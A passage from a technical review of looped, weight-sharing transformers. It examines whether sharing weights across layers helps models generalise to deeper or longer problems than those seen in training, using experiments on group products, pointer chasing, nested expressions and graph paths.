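- Sending 2 to itself is impossible. After four uses every point has reached a cycle, so two points on it can't merge, but here 1 and 2 would both go to 2.
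- Sending 2 to 1 would mean that 1 and 2 swap places. Four uses of any table that swaps two points bring them back to where they started.

This example depends on the exact number of loops, because five loops would allow the swap again. Xue and colleagues prove that, for suitably chosen larger cycles, most sufficiently large loop counts leave only the correct solution.

Their second example is closer to a transformer. A simplified attention layer estimates the coefficients of a linear regression in k loops, after training on problems whose inputs have one of two variances. Let a be the average of those variances, b half their difference and γ the variance in the test. For even k, the training error is always zero, but the test error per coefficient is

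(((a − γ)^k − b^k) / (a^k − b^k))²

With training variances of 1 and 3 and a test variance of 2, this is about 0.11 for two loops, 0.004 for four and 0.0003 for six. As k grows, the best weights for the training problems get closer to ordinary gradient descent, which works for any variance.

The other explanation is that a penalty on large weights discourages shortcuts once the loop can solve the task without them. In a simple case, the model has to double a number, and each loop can multiply it by at most 1.1. Seven loops reach a factor of 1.95 and eight reach 2.14, so the model needs at least eight. It can also take a shortcut by memorising the training outputs, but this doesn't help on new inputs. Training error is below 0.006 throughout, while test error is at least 0.81 with one loop and at most 0.056 with eight or more. Xue and colleagues note that extra loops may not help if a shortcut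 still works when repeated and the penalty doesn't discourage it.

### Identical on familiar problems, far apart on unfamiliar ones

Kuo and colleagues, whose looped models varied so much between runs on longer inputs, attribute the variation to a coincidence in the training data. If the number of loops always equals the length, every 12-digit addition gets exactly 12 loops. A block that finishes and keeps its answer then gets the same training loss as one that is right only at loop 12. On addition, varying the loop count by up to five, so that it no longer always matched the length, lowered the standard deviation of accuracy between runs from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points.

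The link between length and loops can't be the whole cause. Models that always trained with 20 loops had no such link, yet their accuracy still varied by 7.4 points. Training them with 15 to 25 loops instead reduced this to 4.7 without changing their average accuracy of 34.2%. The common problem seems to be training each example at only one loop count. Kuo and colleagues write the gradient at loop count k as

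G_k = Ḡ + ξ_k

where nearby loop counts share Ḡ, and ξ_k is specific to k. Varying k averages out the specific part. To test this, they trained on all the nearby loop counts at every step instead of picking one at random. The variation fell further, to 3.9 points, but average accuracy was lower, at 27.6% instead of 30.9%.

The accuracy of untied models varied by less than one point on the longer additions, probably because it consistently collapsed there. The looped models still varied when either the initial weights or the order of the training data was fixed, so varying just one of them can lead training to a different solution.

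Labovich's running-parity results also show that accuracy on familiar problems can be a poor predictor of accuracy on longer ones. In one setting with input injection but no outer normalisation, all ten runs scored 100% on new 32-bit strings but averaged 81.5% on 512-bit strings, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Mixing the input only into the block's update lowered accuracy to 99.3% on 32-bit strings and to zero on 512-bit strings.

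With that much variation, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 10 points, and the average of three about 17. A comparison based on one run of each architecture could easily favour the worse one. The best run shows that training can find a good solution, but not how often it does. Accuracy on familiar problems can't show in advance which runs will do well on unfamiliar ones, and in Xue's experiment, using it to choose the number of loops would have meant stopping at two. Picking the run with the highest OOD accuracy doesn't solve the problem either, because the same test is then used both to select the model and to evaluate it.

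## Is weight sharing itself the cause?

Looped and untied models usually differ in more than weight sharing. The looped model may also run extra loops at test time, have a wider hidden state, or train with settings that suit it better. The two-hop experiment in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* ruled out depth and computation as explanations for the looped model's advantage, because an untied model with the same amount of both still scored zero on the held-out facts. That task takes only two steps, but a few studies have compared shared and distinct layers at equal depth on tasks with many successive steps.

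In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) compared looped convolutional networks, whose blocks share weights, with untied ones, whose blocks do not. At a given effective depth, the networks differed during training only in this respect. They were trained on running parity with 32-bit strings and tested on 40-bit strings. At 44 layers, the looped networks solved 31.0% of the longer strings and the untied ones 24.8%, with standard errors of 2.6 and 1.7 points. The gap was 3 points at 40 layers and 12 at 48. When the looped networks ran for more iterations than in training, their accuracy rose above 90%. Sharing weights therefore gave a modest advantage at equal depth, and most of the improvement appeared only with extra loops.

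### From one distinct layer to twelve

Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of weight sharing in transformers. Their task is the running product of rearrangements. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) explains this as tracking the order of objects through a series of reshuffles. Suppose four objects start in the order ABCD. Swapping the first two gives BACD, moving the first object to the end gives ACDB, and swapping the last two gives ACBD. After each move, the model has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as all the moves so far.

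The group S4 consists of the 24 rearrangements of four objects, and the group A5 consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. A network of constant depth can compute running products in S4. A5 is the smallest group for which most researchers believe the necessary depth grows with the length of the sequence. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) explains the reasons for this belief.

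Every model in this comparison applied 12 layers, but the number of distinct layers varied from one to 12. A model with two distinct layers alternates between them, so it is a two-layer block looped six times. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison both at constant width and with the width reduced so that every model stored the same number of weights. The table gives the percentage of correct positions in sequences of 64 moves, twice the longest training length, averaged over three runs.

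| Distinct layers | 1 (fully shared) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 (untied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, same width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| S4, same parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| A5, same width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| A5, same parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On both groups, A5 and S4, the untied model does better than the fully shared one when the two have the same width, but worse when they have the same number of weights. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the second comparison that sharing is necessary for learning A5 and helps with longer sequences on S4.

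However, matching the number of weights makes the untied model about 3.5 times narrower (the square root of 12), and A5 may need more width. A model would score roughly 5% by answering the first two positions correctly and guessing the rest. At full width the untied model scored 15%, so distinct layers don't by themselves prevent a model from learning something about A5.

The middle columns give better evidence for sharing. At the same width, every model with two to six distinct layers beat the untied model on both groups, despite storing fewer weights and doing the same amount of computation. When parameter counts were matched, two distinct layers did best on both groups. Some sharing seems to have helped, but cutting the block to a single layer went too far, perhaps because one layer is too small to compute the whole step. When Zhang's team traced the computation inside their usual two-layer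 block, the first layer's attention moved nearly all the information between positions, but the feed-forward networks of both layers contributed.

Each cell has only three runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence, especially on A5, where a run either succeeds or stays stuck near the start of the sequence. In a separate set of 22 looped runs on A5, only eight succeeded. At that rate, all three runs in a cell would fail about a quarter of the time, and one success in three could produce the whole gap between 5% and 10%. However, the narrow models with three or more distinct layers failed in every run. There were nine or twelve such runs (the text and the table give different counts), and at the same success rate they would all fail by chance less than 2% of the time.

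### A frontier that moves at a steady speed

All these scores are low, and the way the looped models work helps explain why. Zhang and colleagues recorded which positions a model had solved after each loop. In every model that learned the task, the solved positions formed an unbroken stretch from the start of the sequence, and each loop extended it by a roughly constant number of positions. Schwarzschild and colleagues had seen a similar order in a convolutional network, which settled the early bits first. The speed of this frontier depended on how many loops the model had in training. These are the median speeds on S4:

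| Loops in training for n positions | Speed needed to finish | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 positions per loop | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Training produced models that were almost exactly as fast as they had to be. Across 23 models, speed grew almost in proportion to the required speed (a power law with exponent 0.98). However, on A5, models that needed four positions per loop managed only about 2.5, and on parity, no model went slower than one position per loop, however many loops it had. The pattern also doesn't prove that training avoids faster solutions, since nobody has shown that faster ones were equally easy to reach.

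To check that the frontier reflects the real computation, Zhang's team replaced the state at one position partway through and let the model finish. This damaged only later positions, and the boundary between safe and vulnerable positions moved at the speed they had measured.

A model with too few loops therefore fails on the late positions, and running more loops on the same input can correct them. One group of S4 models was trained with about eight loops on sequences of length 32. They answered 69% of positions correctly with eight loops, 97% with 16 and 78% with 48. Going from eight loops to 16 let the models finish the computation, but going on to 48 caused overthinking, in which extra loops reduce accuracy.

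This suggests a halting rule: stthe model stops after n/v loops, rounded up, where n is the input length and v is the number of positions the frontier moves per loop. These S4 models move about two positions per loop, so the rule gives 16 loops for length 32, which was the best setting tested. For length 64 it gives 32 loops, where the models scored 60%, while their best score was 66% at 24 loops. The rule requires only a value of v measured on familiar lengths, but it works only when the input length determines the number of steps.

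Every model in the comparison of one to 12 distinct layers stopped after 12 layers, so the comparison shows only how far a model gets in that depth. It doesn't show whether sharing lets a model finish longer sequences when it can keep looping. The two-layer block scored 27% or 28% there with six loops. The S4 models just described also have a two-layer block, and on sequences of 64 moves they scored 21% with four loops and 37% with eight. The six-loop score is therefore about what one would expect if the frontier hadn't reached the end of the sequence when the loops stopped.

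### Does sharing change which algorithm a model learns?

A twelve-layer model can handle 64 moves by combining them pairwise, which takes only six rounds. Li and colleagues trained and fine-tuned ordinary language models on running products and found that they consistently learned one of two variants of this procedure, with no evidence of step-by-step tracking. Zhang and colleagues argue that sharing weights leads training to a sequential algorithm instead of a parallel one. To check that a lack of position information wasn't the reason, they added learned position signals to some looped models. The pairwise procedure would need such signals, but those models still worked through the sequence in order.

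This is plausible, but the evidence about untied models comes mainly from other studies, with different models and training. A controlled test would identify which algorithm shared and untied models learn when trained the same way. If the claim is right, there is also a trade-off, because the sequential algorithm is slower at any fixed depth but can be extended just by repeating the same step more times.

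Sharing weights didn't make that algorithm easy to find. None of the looped models learned S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, under the standard curriculum. S5 is exactly as hard as A5 in circuit theory, so theoretical hardness can't explain why S5 was harder to learn. The obstacle was learning to combine just two moves. The smallest models managed this in about 500 training steps on S4 and 4,000 on A5, but still hadn't on S5 after 40,000. Zhang and colleagues then trained larger models on pairs of moves for 20,000 steps before introducing longer sequences, and all ten runs learned S5.

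Starting from an already successful model also helped. All four A5 models that had trained with one loop per position still learned the task when retrained with far fewer loops, and their frontier then advanced two positions per loop instead of one. Training from scratch with the same reduced number of loops gave mixed results.

The frontier also helps predict which runs will generalise. In three groups of 16 runs, Zhang's team measured how much of a 32-position sequence the frontier had covered after the usual number of loops. The rank correlation between this coverage and accuracy at lengths 64 and 128 was 0.83 on S4, 0.90 on A5 and 0.58 on parity. Path independence, which had predicted generalisation in the maze networks, was never the best predictor here.

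Even successful runs generalised only up to a limited length. Zhang and colleagues trained four looped transformers on running parity, using 32-bit strings and one loop per bit. Two solved every 64-bit string, but no 256-bit strings. At 128 bits, one solved 100% of strings and the other 96%. The remaining two models failed at 64 bits. Bansal and colleagues' convolutional networks reached 512 bits after training on the same data, and solved 90% of those strings even without progressive training.

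Both kinds of network share weights, so something else must explain the difference. Zhang's explanation is that a convolution takes in only nearby bits, which protects it from interference by distant ones, whereas attention covers the whole string. Labovich's results fit this, since the test in which looped transformers did reach 512 bits used a narrow attention window.

### Four layers looped eight times against 32 distinct layers

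Sesodia and colleagues compared the two architectures on their pointer task, with 1 to 15 hops around a cycle of 16 nodes. The main comparison is between a four-layer block looped eight times and an untied 32-layer stack, which uses almost exactly the same amount of computation but has eight times as many weights. A run counts as successful if it reaches 80% accuracy at every hop count.

| Training | Learning rate | Looped, 4 × 8 | Untied, 32 layers |
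|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Standard | 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Standard | 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Extra feedback after layers 8, 16 and 24 | 0.001 | – | 2 of 5 |

The table suggests that the looped model can learn at a wider range of learning rates, including a fast one, 0.001, at which the untied model fails. If all ten runs at that rate had had the same chance of success, a split this favourable to looping would happen about once in 250 times. At 0.0003, the untied model succeeded in only one fewer run than the looped model, though the looped model learned faster, after 45,000 steps on average compared with 55,000.

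The extra feedback in the last row trains the untied model to predict the next token from three intermediate layers as well as the last one. With it, two runs at the fast rate succeeded that had failed without it, which confirms that 32 distinct layers can represent a solution and that training often fails to find it.

The two models also differed in ways unrelated to sharing. Only the looped model received a learned signal for the loop number, and only its attention and feed-forward outputs started at zero. Removing the loop signal did limited harm, and three of four runs still succeeded. The starting weights are a bigger concern because nobody tested them separately here, and they affected extrapolation in Kohli's experiments. An untied stack whose outputs also started at zero might tolerate the faster rate.

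Other looped models in the same study suggest that the starting weights aren't the whole explanation. At a learning rate of 0.001 and an effective depth of 32, blocks of two, four and eight layers succeeded in at least four of five runs. A block of 16 layers looped twice never succeeded, although it had the same kind of starting weights and loop signal. Reducing the number of distinct layers from 16 to eight therefore turned failure into success without a change in initialisation. Effective depth also mattered, since the best looped models succeeded in only two of five runs at a depth of 16, and none succeeded at a depth of eight or less. However, all these comparisons used the same fast learning rate, so the 16-layer block might also succeed at a slower one.

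A cycle of 16 nodes allows a possible shortcut, because going 12 hops forwards leads to the same node as going four hops backwards. Sesodia and colleagues therefore also tried cycles of 32 nodes, again with up to 15 hops, at the rate where both models had succeeded. Three looped runs solved chains of up to six, zero and one hops, while all three untied runs solved chains of up to one hop.

Because training covers every hop count, these results show how easily each model learns the task, not whether it can handle unfamiliar structure. A model that learns more easily won't necessarily do better on chains longer than any in its training data.

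### A staircase of intermediate nodes

Sesodia and colleagues next examined whether successful looped and untied models follow the chain in the same way. They fitted linear classifiers, called probes, to the hidden state after every layer to predict each node along the route. To avoid crediting the model with what a probe had learned itself, they subtracted the accuracy of a second probe fitted to shuffled labels. A node counted as readable if the difference was at least 0.5. The table gives the first layer at which each node on a four-hop route became readable, in one run of each successful model.

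| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, rate 0.001 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |
| Untied, rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, extra feedback, rate 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The looped model's nodes become readable one after another. In the untied model, almost nothing is readable for 25 layers, and then the whole route appears within five. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* found a similarly late pattern in untied models that recalled memorised facts, though with only one run per setting. With extra feedback, the untied model's nodes also became readable one after another, so this pattern doesn't require weight sharing.

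As in Zhang's experiments, the number of hops the looped models advanced per loop depended on how many loops they had. On eight-hop questions, models with eight or 16 loops usually advanced about one hop per loop, while a model with only four loops advanced several. One 16-loop run answered 99% of its eight-hop questions correctly although hops 2 to 7 never became readable, so a model can succeed without the intermediate hops becoming readable one after another.

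Even if a node can be read from the hidden state, it might not affect the answer. To test this, Sesodia's team took the hidden state from a second prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node, copied it into the first prompt's run, and ran the remaining loops. On six-hop questions, two of three runs always gave the second prompt's answer when the state was copied after the second loop or later. The third run did so only when it was copied after the sixth.

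This shows that the copied state determines the answer, but not that each loop looks up the next link from the current node. A stricter test copied the state from a second prompt with a different cycle into the first. If the model continued from the current node, it would follow the second prompt's links up to the copy and the first prompt's links afterwards. Only one of five runs ever gave that combined answer more often than chance, and then only 19% of the time. So there is good evidence that intermediate nodes appear in order, but only weak evidence for a reusable lookup that works on any cycle, which the model would need to extrapolate to longer chains.

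### Why identical settings are not neutral

Sharing weights alters how a learning rate affects a model, because every loop contributes to each update of the shared weights and is then changed by it. In *Loop-μP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out the consequences for the hidden state. Layers with unrelated weights push it in unrelated directions, so 16 steps of length 1 move it only about 4 units, the square root of 16. A repeated block tends to push it in similar directions each time, so the distance it moves can grow in proportion to the number of steps. The effect of a single training update accumulates across loops in a similar way.

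In their language models with a 12-layer block, the best learning rate was 0.00125 with one or two loops and 0.00075 with eight. At rates of 0.003 and above, training diverged with four or more loops. Dividing each layer's contribution by the number of loops kept the best rate at 0.00125 at every loop count and gave lower error than the alternatives they tried.

In *DeepLoop*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion for models that multiply the old hidden state by a factor α before adding each layer's output. An existing rule for untied models of depth N sets α to (2N)^(1/4) and scales some of the starting weights by (8N)^(−1/4). If the loops' gradients point in similar directions, both exponents have to double, to 1/2 and −1/2. At an effective depth of 32, α then rises from 2.8 to 8 and the factor for those weights falls from 0.25 to 0.06. In their language models, doubling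 the exponents lowered the error at every loop count above one and made almost no difference without looping.

By this reasoning, a looped model should need a lower learning rate than an untied one of the same depth, yet Sesodia's looped model tolerated a higher one. Its zero starting weights may partly explain this, since they prevent any build-up across loops at the start of training. Giving both models the same learning rate and initialisation doesn't make the comparison fair, because the best settings for one can be higher or lower than for the other.

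### What a fair test would hold fixed

The main comparison should give the looped and untied models the same width, effective depth, data and computation, and let the number of weights differ, since that is what sharing changes. The rest of the architecture should match too, so if the looped model gets a signal for each loop or receives its input again, the untied model should get the same at the corresponding layers. *Truncate or Not?* shows how to do this in language models. In its untied model, each copy of the block has its own input injection and normalisation, and starts from the same kind of initial weights as the looped model.

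A second comparison can match the number of weights, but the results should include how much narrower this makes the untied model. Models with intermediate amounts of sharing are useful in both comparisons. In Zhang's table, they did better than both the looped and the untied models at equal width. Comparing only those two would not have shown this.

The learning rate and the scale of the starting weights need separate tuning for each model, with the same number of attempts. Researchers should make these choices on problems that are not in the final test. Training length can also matter. Some models generalise long after they have fitted their training data, so stopping both models at the same step may favour the faster learner.

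The number of runs also matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small untied transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly, so the average described neither group. The share of successful runs is more informative in such cases, but estimating it takes many runs. By the usual sample-size formula, it takes about 30 runs of each model to distinguish a 36% success rate, like that of Zhang's looped models on A5, from a 70% one.

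The test should also use several tasks, because the advantage may not carry over between them. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found that fixed-depth models barely extrapolated on a graph task but slightly outperformed a much smaller looped model on logic and text.

Finally, the test problems need a structure that was absent from training, and both models should first be tested at the depth they were trained with. Any difference at that depth reflects how sharing weights affected learning. Running the looped model on the same problems with more loops then measures the separate benefit of extra depth at test time.

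## How much structure has to be supplied by hand?

Researchers have usually given some help to looped models that solve much deeper problems than those in training. Fan's team, for example, gave their models the number of loops each training problem needed. Others have fixed in advance which tokens can exchange information, or trained each loop on the correct intermediate results. Such help can produce gains that look like a benefit of sharing weights, so it matters how much of the solution it supplies.

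### Working outwards from the innermost brackets

The largest jump in depth comes from a model with a great deal of structure built in. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues designed a one-layer looped model that evaluates fully bracketed expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)), where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each loop evaluates all the most deeply nested brackets at once and leaves the rest unchanged.

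The model finds those brackets by counting. An opening bracket adds 1, a closing bracket subtracts 1, and other symbols add nothing. The model keeps one running total from the left and another from the right, with the signs reversed, and takes the larger total at each position:

| Symbol | ( | ( | 1 | or | 0 | ) | and | ( | not | 0 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
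| Total from the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The positions with the highest value, here 2, form a mask over what this loop should evaluate. The model needs both totals because the total from the left drops too early to include the closing bracket, and the one from the right leaves out the opening bracket.

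The mask confines attention to two separate stretches, (1 or 0) and (not 0). Within each stretch, attention sends the operands' vectors to the operator's position and adds them up. The position of "or" then holds a tally of one 1, one 0 and one "or", and the position of "not" holds one 0 and one "not".

The feed-forward network looks up the result for each tally. Only eight tallies are possible, three for "and", three for "or" and two for "not". In this example, both results are 1. The model writes each result at the operator's position, blanks out the rest of the stretch and copies everything outside the mask unchanged. This leaves (1 and 1), which the next loop turns into 1. No brackets remain, so the model halts. An expression nested d levels deep takes exactly d loops.

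Ito and colleagues first set the weights by hand and proved that the model is correct at any depth. They then trained it from random weights on three tasks: Boolean logic (280 weights), arithmetic modulo 10 (924 weights) and ListOps (4,416 weights), which applies operations such as maximum, median and sum to nested lists of digits. They trained only on expressions nested one or two levels deep. An exact solution was reached in 28 of the 30 runs, and the resulting models answered every test problem correctly at depths from 3 to 30. The longest problem had 41,389 tokens.

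Little structure was left to learn in training. Judging by the Boolean model's dimensions, seven of its 280 weights set how each symbol counts towards the totals, 56 control attention and 217 make up the lookup table. The running totals, the separate stretches, the copying and the halting rule are built into the architecture. During training, the model also ran exactly as many loops as the expression had levels, and it was given the correct final content of every position, not only the answer.

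### The same brackets without the mask

To check whether the brackets alone make these tasks easy, the team trained an ordinary looped transformer, with standard attention and no mask, on the same expressions for the same number of epochs. At test time, they specified how many loops to run. The table gives its percentage accuracy with learned position signals.

| Task | Depth 2 (in training) | Depth 3 | Depth 10 | Guessing |
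|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Boolean | 100 | 55 | 48 | 50 |
| ListOps | 98 | 37 | 7 | 10 |

Two other ways of encoding position did little better, reaching at most 23%, 61% and 43% on the three tasks at depth 3. Sharing weights and supplying the right number of loops was therefore not enough, even with the brackets explicit in the input.

However, the training schedule may not have suited the ordinary looped transformer. On arithmetic and ListOps, only one run in five with each position encoding fitted the training depths, and the table includes only those runs. The others had not finished converging, so Ito and colleagues don't claim that an ordinary looped transformer can't learn these tasks. It also trained with only one or two loops, whereas extra loops helped Kohli's models only if they had trained with more than four. And because Ito and colleagues didn't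 remove the special model's components one at a time, we can't tell how much each one contributes.

The exact results also depend on what the input makes explicit. The brackets in (2 + (3 × 4)) show that multiplication comes first, but the model has no mechanism for working this out from 2 + 3 × 4. The tally also ignores order, so 5 − 3 would look the same as 3 − 5. For ListOps, where one bracketed list can directly follow another, the team had to add a blank token after every closing bracket to keep neighbouring lists apart. The model also can't do long addition with carries.

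CRvNN, a recursive network with 521,611 weights, has to infer the order of operations itself. It did much worse after the same shallow training on ListOps, with accuracy falling from 96% at depth 2 to 67% at depth 3 and 17% at depth 10.

### Three tasks with progressively less help

Chen tested one design on three tasks, each giving the model less information than the last about which tokens belong together. The design runs a single layer repeatedly, and a learned gate controls how much of each loop's output enters the state. The gate initially keeps about 88% of the old state, which limits how much an untrained layer can disrupt it. Training varies the number of loops and gives feedback only on the final answer.

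The model receives the most hand-supplied structure in the graph task, where it has to decide whether a path leads from one node to another. An adjacency mask allows attention only between nodes joined by an edge, so information can move at most one hop per loop. The model was trained on paths of one to five hops and tested on paths of up to 12.

The nested logic task uses expressions such as !((T&F)|(!(T|F))), where "!" means "not", "&" means "and" and "|" means "or". The model has no mask and uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between tokens. Training expressions had a nesting depth of up to 8, and test expressions up to 14.

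In the last task, the model reads shuffled sentences about family relations, mixed with irrelevant ones, and judges whether a stated relation is correct. Each step up to a parent counts as +1 and each step down to a child as −1, so a chain with one step each way adds up to 0, which stands for "sibling". Position still helps with word order within a sentence, but the order of the sentences reveals nothing about the chain. The model was trained on chains of two to five steps and tested on chains of up to nine.

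Each cell gives the average percentage accuracy on problems deeper than those in training, followed by the number of weights. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Graph | Nested logic | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformer | 57 (0.8M) | 97 (6.4M) | at most 62 (4.0M) |
| Looped, learned halting | 62 (0.2M) | 91 (0.9M) | 57 (0.9M) |
| Looped, Chen's design | 75 (0.2M) | 95 (1.0M) | 60 (1.0M) |
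| Looped, stabilising parts removed | 71 (0.2M) | 97 (0.9M) | 62 (0.9M) |

The graph average of 75% combines perfect accuracy at six and eight hops with guessing at ten and twelve. The fixed-depth transformer scored 77% at six hops and guessed from eight onwards. The mask may explain much of the shared-weight model's advantage. The fixed-depth model has about six layers, judging by its number of weights. If it used the same mask, information could travel only about six hops, so it could not have solved longer paths however well it was trained. In that case, the result shows the benefit of adding loops at test time, but not whether sharing led to a better solution at equal depth.

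Adding loops helped the looped model only up to a limit. Running up to 20 loops didn't let it solve ten-hop paths, but doubling its width did. This limit matches the finite range that Yang and colleagues found in their simpler graph models.

On the two sequence tasks, the fixed-depth transformers did as well as the looped model or slightly better, but they had at least four times as many weights. Both kinds of model did well on deeper logic and badly on longer family chains. The looped model scored above 90% at depth 14 in logic, but its accuracy on family relations fell to 66% or a little more at six and seven steps and was close to guessing at nine. Chen suggests that each additional step is another chance to follow the wrong link. The tasks differ in more than the help they provide, so this decline can't all be attributed to missing structure.

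The stabilising parts made little difference to average accuracy. Removing the gate (and, on the sequence tasks, the small starting scale of each layer's output) slightly raised accuracy on logic and family relations. The gate mainly made training more reliable. On the graph task, accuracy ranged from 62% to 76% across the three runs without it, but differed by only a fraction of a point across runs with it.

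Learned halting worked less well than setting the number of loops by hand. When the model learned when to halt, the source and target nodes stopped after about 3 loops on one-hop paths and only about 4.5 on paths of eight to twelve hops. Training rewarded early stopping and never required a longer run. These counts are only a rough measure of how far information travelled, because nodes that are still running can keep passing it on.

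### When should a loop know the answer?

Another way to help is to give the model feedback after every loop. Chen tested this on the graph task with a loss that mixes two kinds of feedback:

L = (1 − α) × (error after the last loop) + α × (average error over all loops)

With α = 0, only the final answer counts. The table gives average accuracy over five runs of a model twice as wide as the one above.

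| α | Ten-hop paths, enough loops | Twelve-hop paths, one loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 51 | 65 |

Even a small amount of early feedback reduced accuracy on ten-hop paths to the level of guessing. The last column suggests why. After one loop, information has crossed only one edge, so following the path can't reveal whether it reaches a node twelve hops away. Yet the models trained with early feedback did better than guessing at that point. Chen infers that they had learned shortcuts, perhaps based on how many edges leave the starting node or how dense the graph is. Making these models wider improved their training accuracy without helping them on longer paths, whereas models trained only on the final answer made use of the extra width.

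The problem was asking for the final answer before the model could have computed it. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, instead asked each loop only for results that it could have reached by then. Their problems are sets of equations modulo 23, such as:

- a = 20, b = 2, c = 6
- d = a + b = 22, e = b + c = 8
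- f = d × e = 176, which is 15 modulo 23

After the first loop, the model has to give a, b and c. After the second it also has to give d and e, and after the third f. The loss is

L = Σ_t Σ_i [depth(i) ≤ t] × error(i, t)

where error(i, t) is the model's error on variable i after loop t. The bracket equals 1 if the variable's depth is at most t and 0 otherwise, so the model never has to guess ahead. A model trained this way solved much larger problems than any in training, as long as it also had some other help.

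Le and colleagues describe a related method, RELAY, which trains successive loops to predict successive steps of an annotated solution. They also report that a small amount of early feedback on the final output can be harmless. In a two-loop version of the language model Gemma, raising the weight on the first loop's error from 0.01 to 0.05 changed accuracy after the second loop from 52.4% to 52.6%, and raising the weight to 0.30 lowered accuracy to 52.2%. Those scores come from ordinary language benchmarks, so they don't show whether early feedback would reduce accuracy on problems that need more steps than any in training.

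### Four kinds of help, added in turn

Altabaa and colleagues trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. They counted a problem as solved only if the model got every variable right. Their full model had three other kinds of help besides the feedback at each loop.

The number of loops grows with the depth of the equations, so deeper problems get more computation. After each loop, the model converts its state into definite symbols. For each token, it picks the most likely value, variable name, operation and type of symbol, then looks up the standard vectors for those choices. If the state is close to "22" but slightly off, the next loop starts from exactly "22", so small errors don't build up. Baton, the two-hop model that turns its bridge entity back into a token, uses a similar idea. Training occasionally replaces a value with a wrong one, which teaches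 the model to correct mistakes.

The experiments added these parts in turn:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Feedback on final values only, fixed number of loops or layers | Fails beyond small problems, even at sizes seen in training |
| Written intermediate steps (chain of thought) | Nearly perfect up to 32 variables, some success up to about 40 |
| Matched loops and feedback at each loop | Better than written steps, but slowly declines on larger problems |
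| The same, with conversion to symbols | Much better on larger problems |
| The same, with deliberate errors in training | Nearly perfect up to 128 variables |

The first row is the closest thing here to a test of sharing, because it includes both looped and untied models. The best looped model ran two layers four times, and the best untied model had eight layers of the same width. The looped model did slightly better, but neither learned the task well. The rows below all involve extra help, and no untied model received the same loop-by-loop feedback and conversion to symbols, so the large improvement can't be credited to sharing alone.

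Each part also depended on others. Training with deliberate errors did not help significantly when the block had two layers, but it did with four, perhaps because a block has to repair an old mistake before it can do the next step. A relative position encoding was by far the best for the full model, whereas chain of thought extended best to larger problems with no position signal. The researchers chose the best configuration for each method by its accuracy on problems of 8 to 128 variables, so they selected the models partly on the test problems, and the results show each method at its best.

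The team also traced how one successful two-layer model works. In each loop, the first layer copies the names of the variables in an equation to the position of the result, the second layer uses those names to fetch their values, and the last feed-forward network adds them modulo 23. This procedure doesn't depend on the number of equations, which helps explain why it still works on problems four times as large.

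### An earlier design with more general help

Several of these ideas appeared earlier in a looped model that had no built-in information about brackets and was given no intermediate answers. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, based this model on the Universal Transformer. They argued that a model can combine operations in any order only if every operation is available at every step, which sharing weights easily provides. They said it also needs enough loops for the longest chain of operations, a way to leave a token unchanged until it needs processing, and a tendency to attend to the nearest match.

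A copy gate lets tokens wait. If u is the new state that a loop proposes for a position and h is the old one, the result is

h(t+1) = g × u + (1 − g) × h(t)

where the gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what attention has just gathered. It starts close to 0, so most positions initially stay as they are.

Geometric attention favours the nearest match. It gives each possible match j a probability P_j and then reduces it if anything closer also matches:

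A_j = P_j × Π (1 − P_k), over all positions k closer than j

If two tokens both match with probability 0.9, the nearer one gets a weight of 0.9 and the farther one gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

In one test, models had to apply a chain of memorised functions to a symbol. They trained on chains of up to five functions and were tested on chains of nine or ten. The functions appeared either in the order the model had to apply them or in reverse. All the transformers in the table share weights across depth. Guessing among the eight symbols would score 12.5%.

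| Model | In order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 13 | 12 |
| Relative positions | 23 | 13 |
| Relative positions and copy gate | 99 | 19 |
| Geometric attention, no copy gate | 16 | 15 |
| Geometric attention and copy gate | 100 | 100 |

Sharing weights alone barely improved performance on longer chains. The copy gate helped most, but with relative positions it worked for only one direction of the chain. That model had learned to find the last function by its distance from the position where the answer appears. In the reversed version, this distance changes with the length of the chain, so the rule failed on longer chains. A position encoding can lead a model to learn a rule that fits every training example but fails on the test.

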